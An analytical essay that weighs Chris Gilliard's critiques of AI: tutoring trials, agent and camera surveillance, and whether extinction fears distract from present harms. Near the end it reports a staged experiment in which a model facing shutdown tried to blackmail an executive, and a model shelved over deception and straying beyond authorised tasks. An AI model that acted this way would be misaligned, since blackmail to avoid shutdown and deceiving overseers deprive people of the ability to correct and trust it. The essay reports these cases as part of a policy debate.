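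None of these trials tests Gilliard's claim that poorer students will get something worse than richer students get, because that would require comparing an AI tutor with a human one. The trials compare AI with ordinary teaching. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research that found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations for tutoring programmes, roughly four or five times the effect they found for Khanmigo. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme.

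*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human tutoring directly, and its results fit Gilliard's view less well. It randomly assigned 2,383 participants to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated videos. They were preparing for questions of the kind used in the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains overall, and students with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, compared with a market rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor. More expensive AI tutors did not reliably produce larger gains, and one model achieved gains similar to those of another that cost 20 times as much.

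Handshake AI, the company behind StudentBench, tested one hour of exam preparation, mostly on people aged 18 to 23, and excluded sessions in which students made little effort. The test established equivalence for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal ones. The Tennessee children had months of access to a tutor and mostly ignored it. LA School Report describes another programme whose students were supposed to do an hour a week but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another. A human tutor may be worth paying for largely because children find a person harder to ignore.

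So "bullshit engine", Gilliard's phrase for the AI tutor of the future, doesn't fit the best current systems, at least in a subject like mathematics. The inequality he describes could still persist. A cheap AI tutor is an improvement if a school would otherwise offer no individual help. But if the school uses it as a reason to cut teachers or stop asking for human tutors, its students may lose something that richer children keep. Teachers stayed in the classroom in both the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials, so the results don't show what happens without them.

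### When tracking becomes the benefit

Gilliard's third argument connects generative AI to luxury surveillance. Technology companies, he told Navaroli, used to offer a service and ask to watch people "a little bit" in return. He thinks this was always a lie, because the companies never watched only a little. Data brokers keep categories of people such as parents whose child has just died of cancer, and Facebook's tracking code has turned up on doctors' websites. With generative AI, he says, companies present the surveillance itself as the benefit. They promise that a device that can watch you sleep and listen to you talk to your partner will help you "optimize" your life.

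Altman has made a similar pitch. He reportedly wanted AI to resemble a "super-competent colleague that knows absolutely everything" about a user's life, and in another report he mused that a court might subpoena such an AI. The listing for a radio interview with Gilliard, Hurst's *Chris Gilliard on what AI is really for* (2024), links to both reports.

A chatbot can answer a question using only what someone types, but an agent that arranges a dinner with friends may need to read a calendar, search messages to see who is coming, open a browser and pay a deposit. Each permission makes sense for the task, but together they expose much of a person's life. People have more reason to grant these permissions if the agent works well.

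Gilliard credits Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal with shaping his thinking on agents. She and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari spoke about them at a hackers' congress in December 2025. The summary on the Chaos Computer Club's *AI Agent, AI Spy* page gives the example of Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a "photographic memory" of what someone does on a computer. Signal encrypts messages between devices, but that doesn't protect them if the operating system records them on the screen. LeVasseur (2026), in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, adds that surveillance built into hardware can reach everyone who uses the machine, including people who never chose the feature. An agent that kept its data on the owner's device and had access only to what a task required would be less dangerous, and would fit the exceptions Gilliard makes for home cameras and fitness trackers.

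Companies are also using AI agents to track their customers. In *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup* (October 2026), Dupré reported on Outlit, whose agents search call logs, sales records and social media posts to build profiles of its clients' business customers, often with advice on what to sell them. One founder openly called this surveillance and described it as the way companies can serve their customers. The start-up's pitch clearly presents tracking as a benefit, though it doesn't show how many companies will buy the product.

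People have kept some of the obscurity that Gilliard values almost by accident, because nobody examines much of what is recorded about them. AI also removes that protection. Police body cameras have recorded untold hours of video that nobody has watched, because paying people to watch it would cost too much. Gilliard says the promise of generative AI is that something will now go through all of it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which captures what they said. He expects an "era of mass spying". Written reports also go unread. McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, says the US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them.

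Ring's Search Party, the lost-dog feature in the company's 2026 Super Bowl advert, shows how this works on home cameras. When someone reports a missing dog, AI scans saved footage from nearby outdoor cameras that have the feature switched on. The owner of a camera with a possible match gets an alert and decides whether to share the clip, according to GeekWire's *What Ring's Search Party actually does*. The search expires after a few hours unless someone renews it. In 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, Gilliard called the advert a clumsy attempt to "put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality".

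The safeguards are real, but only the camera's owner can use them, and a passerby has no say in whether software examines the recording. 404 Media warns that Ring could adapt the feature to look for suspected criminals or undocumented immigrants. That would be dangerous if the AI worked badly, as face recognition did in the wrongful arrests in Detroit, but also if it worked well, because the police could then find almost anyone who passed a participating camera. Gilliard's doubts about whether AI can work as promised make this warning sound less urgent than it is.

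## Does talk of AI extinction distract from present harms?

Gilliard published his essay on ChatGPT on 2 March 2023, just before extinction became a mainstream subject. About three weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used an open letter to call for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher who had quit Google that month to warn about the dangers of AI.

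Gilliard was therefore answering OpenAI rather than either letter. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent an existential threat from artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. As Gilliard presented it, the company feared a future of "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He wrote that Altman's promises of chatbot doctors and tutors already looked like "exactly that kind of dystopia for poor, disabled, and marginalized people."

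The comparison works for the dangers on that list, because accidents and disruption can harm one group and spare another. A patient whose chatbot misses her illness has suffered an accident even if nobody else has. The comparison works much less well for extinction. A government can still fix an unequal health service, but nobody could recover from extinction, including the people Gilliard is defending.

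Other direct statements by Gilliard about extinction are hard to find, though he posts so often that some may exist. In the same essay he mocks press accounts that present ChatGPT as both a wonder and "a scary harbinger of the world to come", and he seems to regard the fear as part of the hype. A year earlier he had told the Carnegie Council that much of the news about emerging technology was "just a gigantic hype cycle". He doesn't say in either remark that fear of extinction draws attention away from other harms. Bender and Hanna do say that, but Gilliard's appearance on their podcast doesn't show that he agrees.

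Critics of existential-risk talk often treat three separate claims as one. The claims need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. Gilliard claims that the feared future has already arrived for some people. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The corporate-interest claim is that fear of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and steering regulators towards remote dangers.

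### A catastrophe for whom?

Meredith Whittaker of Signal makes a point similar to Gilliard's at greater length. In an interview excerpted in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a danger that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that these groups don't matter until that person is at risk.

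This is a good objection to anyone who calls present harms trivial. The May 2023 statement did not call them trivial, although it did not mention them either. Some philosophers, known as longtermists, come closer to the view Whittaker attacks, because they hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain that on this view even a 1 percent chance of extinction can outweigh any injustice to living people, because it is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people.

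But the number is alarming even without counting those future people. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive today is equivalent, on average, to more than 80 million deaths. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, points out that most people who work on the problem expect the danger within years or decades. The real dispute is over the 1 percent. AlgorithmWatch has a fair point here, since such figures come from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. That is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one.

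### Did attention move?

Hanna and Bender make the distraction argument most directly in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, a growing surveillance dragnet, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography, then accuse corporate labs of misdirecting regulators "to imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they call toothless.

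Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. People and institutions have finite attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is true, but it doesn't tell us what gets less attention as a result. Attention to extinction might come at the expense of some unrelated subject, or it might make people more curious about AI in general and so help critics of present harms. Critics also say extinction talk increases hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the fear.

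Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk camp, looked for signs in 2023 that talk of extinction was displacing attention to present harms. He found that Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that hypothetical dangers could divert money and lawmakers' attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month looks more like displacement. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those matters.

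Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, received $1.1 million over two years. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

Grunewald's other evidence is weaker. Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster around the time extinction was in the news. Google searches for most critics and their organisations held steady or rose. Using a statistical model of the search data, he estimated that interest in existential risk raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and lowered interest in copyright, each by about 0.3 standard deviations, but most effects were indistinguishable from zero. He admits that the model probably leaves out other causes.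 He also compared the debate to environmentalism, where people seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting from bird deaths or overfishing, but decided the comparison proved little because so few environmentalists care only about present damage.

This evidence is enough to reject the idea that extinction talk quickly deprived its critics of money and publicity, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. Foundations take months to approve a grant, Grunewald wrote in December 2023, and the critics might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

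### What the headlines did to readers

The best experimental evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

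Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

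One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop, and in the first, extinction headlines slightly strengthened belief that AI could cause immediate harms. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be a more exact title.

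In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people respond more to warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract the public from present harms.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in taking Hoes and Gilardi's findings to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a senator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about one can't spend that afternoon on the other. Reading five headlines once is also very different from spending years in a policy world that rewards work on certain subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age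 of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Senators, funders and prosecutors

AlgorithmWatch tries to show influence at that level. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

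That is a real route to influence, but existential risk doesn't seem to have dominated the forums. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender complains that one of the nine dealt entirely with existential risk, but the other eight did not. The $336 million doesn't show that extinction work displaced work on AI's present harms either, since a donor drawn to AI by fear of extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets. A fair test would be to follow the same funders and committees over several years and see what they cut.

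The podcast episode was about Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spoken publicly about both the existential threat of AI and its effects on work. In April 2026 he hosted a panel on the existential threat, and he complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of it. Hanna criticised him for mentioning labour and data centres only in passing. But the guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that a few weeks earlier she had watched Sanders appear with union leaders to talk about AI and work, and that apart from a few remarks he had been "really on point".

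In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The next month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over present harms, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups.

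Widespread fear of extinction evidently doesn't stop officials from acting on present harms. But these cases concern people who chose to use a chatbot, especially children. We can learn little from them about whether officials are neglecting the people Gilliard worries about most, those who never chose the technology, such as a man arrested after a false face-recognition match.

### Who profits from the fear?

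Altman told ABC News in March 2023 that people should be happy OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its own technology. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant explained how such remarks could help sell the technology. A frightening product sounds like one that will change the world. Managers worry that competitors will automate first, so they buy it without knowing whether it works. Each dire warning also brings more news coverage, which presents the people selling the product as the experts on its dangers.

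Merchant said he didn't know how far any of this was deliberate. He also asked why OpenAI would sell its technology to Microsoft and put it in front of everyone who used Bing if it believed the technology was so dangerous. That is a good question, though the decision may reveal more about OpenAI's willingness to take risks than about whether its fears are sincere. In the company's defense, Hendrix said it had described the possible harms of its products early, while social media executives had taken two decades and many subpoenas to do the same.

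Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it doesn't threaten today's profits. If AI stays under control, companies keep their business, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. But this argument doesn't account for the remedies proposed by people who worry about extinction. The pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted would have cost the leading laboratories a great deal. Companies can also find the distraction argument useful. Grunewald quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warning in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges".

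Merchant could be entirely right about the marketing and the danger could still be real. Makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fires are a real danger. A seller's warning isn't evidence either way, and the only way to find out whether the danger is real is to examine the technology.

### When a control problem is a present harm

Bender and Hanna consider the danger imaginary. On the Sanders episode, Bender said artificial superintelligence would never happen. When the AI researcher David Krueger said that leading companies used AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research, Hanna called it "bullshit". Krueger was broadly right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, without human help.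 That is far from superintelligence, but it is no longer reasonable to treat the subject as science fiction.

The panel also discussed an experiment in which an AI system, told it would be shut down, tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Bender dismissed this as interactive fiction that Anthropic had written with its model Claude. She has a point, because a staged scenario can't show how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use.

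A decision by OpenAI is harder to dismiss as advertising. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as people intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but a company is unlikely to promote a product by withholding it for deceiving people.

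This evidence shows that some of the control problems people once discussed in theory now occur in finished models, though it doesn't show that AI will cause extinction. These problems can hurt someone long before they threaten humanity. An agent with access to a person's messages and bank account has already harmed her if it ignores the limits she set. Gilliard's worry about what agents can see and a safety researcher's worry about whether they follow instructions both apply to that case.

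### Shared remedies, and surveillance

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It argues that we should care about both present harms and extinction risk, and about how they are connected. Independent audits, legal liability and testing before release could help address both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could also make other existential risks worse, but doesn't estimate by how much.

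AlgorithmWatch takes a middle position, closer to the critics. It accepts that long-term risks are serious and is willing to borrow forecasting methods, but it wants to start with human rights, democratic control and the communities AI already affects. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, leaving them unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They think longtermists neglect such effects because these are hard to model, and concede that this needs more research. Anyone who finds this account plausible has a reason to care about Gilliard's subjects, even if extinction is their only concern. The priorities still differ in places, since testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon doesn't help someone wrongly arrested in Detroit.

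Mass surveillance looks like the most promising common ground between the two camps, partly because the technology already exists but its worst uses may lie ahead. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agents using AI personas to join protesters' private chats, then matching the members to their purchases and faces. He had reported on Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved beyond catching one $8,500 donation to a terrorist group. Like Gilliard, Ball thinks AI can now go through the data that nobody had time to examine, so he thinks whether governments build such a system depends on policy and budgets.

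Some organisations already work on both extinction risk and present harms. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, discussed AI's existential risks at length in an April 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. In September, the Center released *Flock is Just the Beginning*, a podcast episode on AI-powered policing.

The agreement could break down over enforcement. A government that fears uncontrolled AI may want to inspect the data centres where companies train large models, which would put few ordinary people under surveillance. But a company that wants to stop people from designing weapons with its chatbot has a reason to examine every user's conversations. People who depend on a free chatbot for medical advice would be among the least able to refuse that surveillance.
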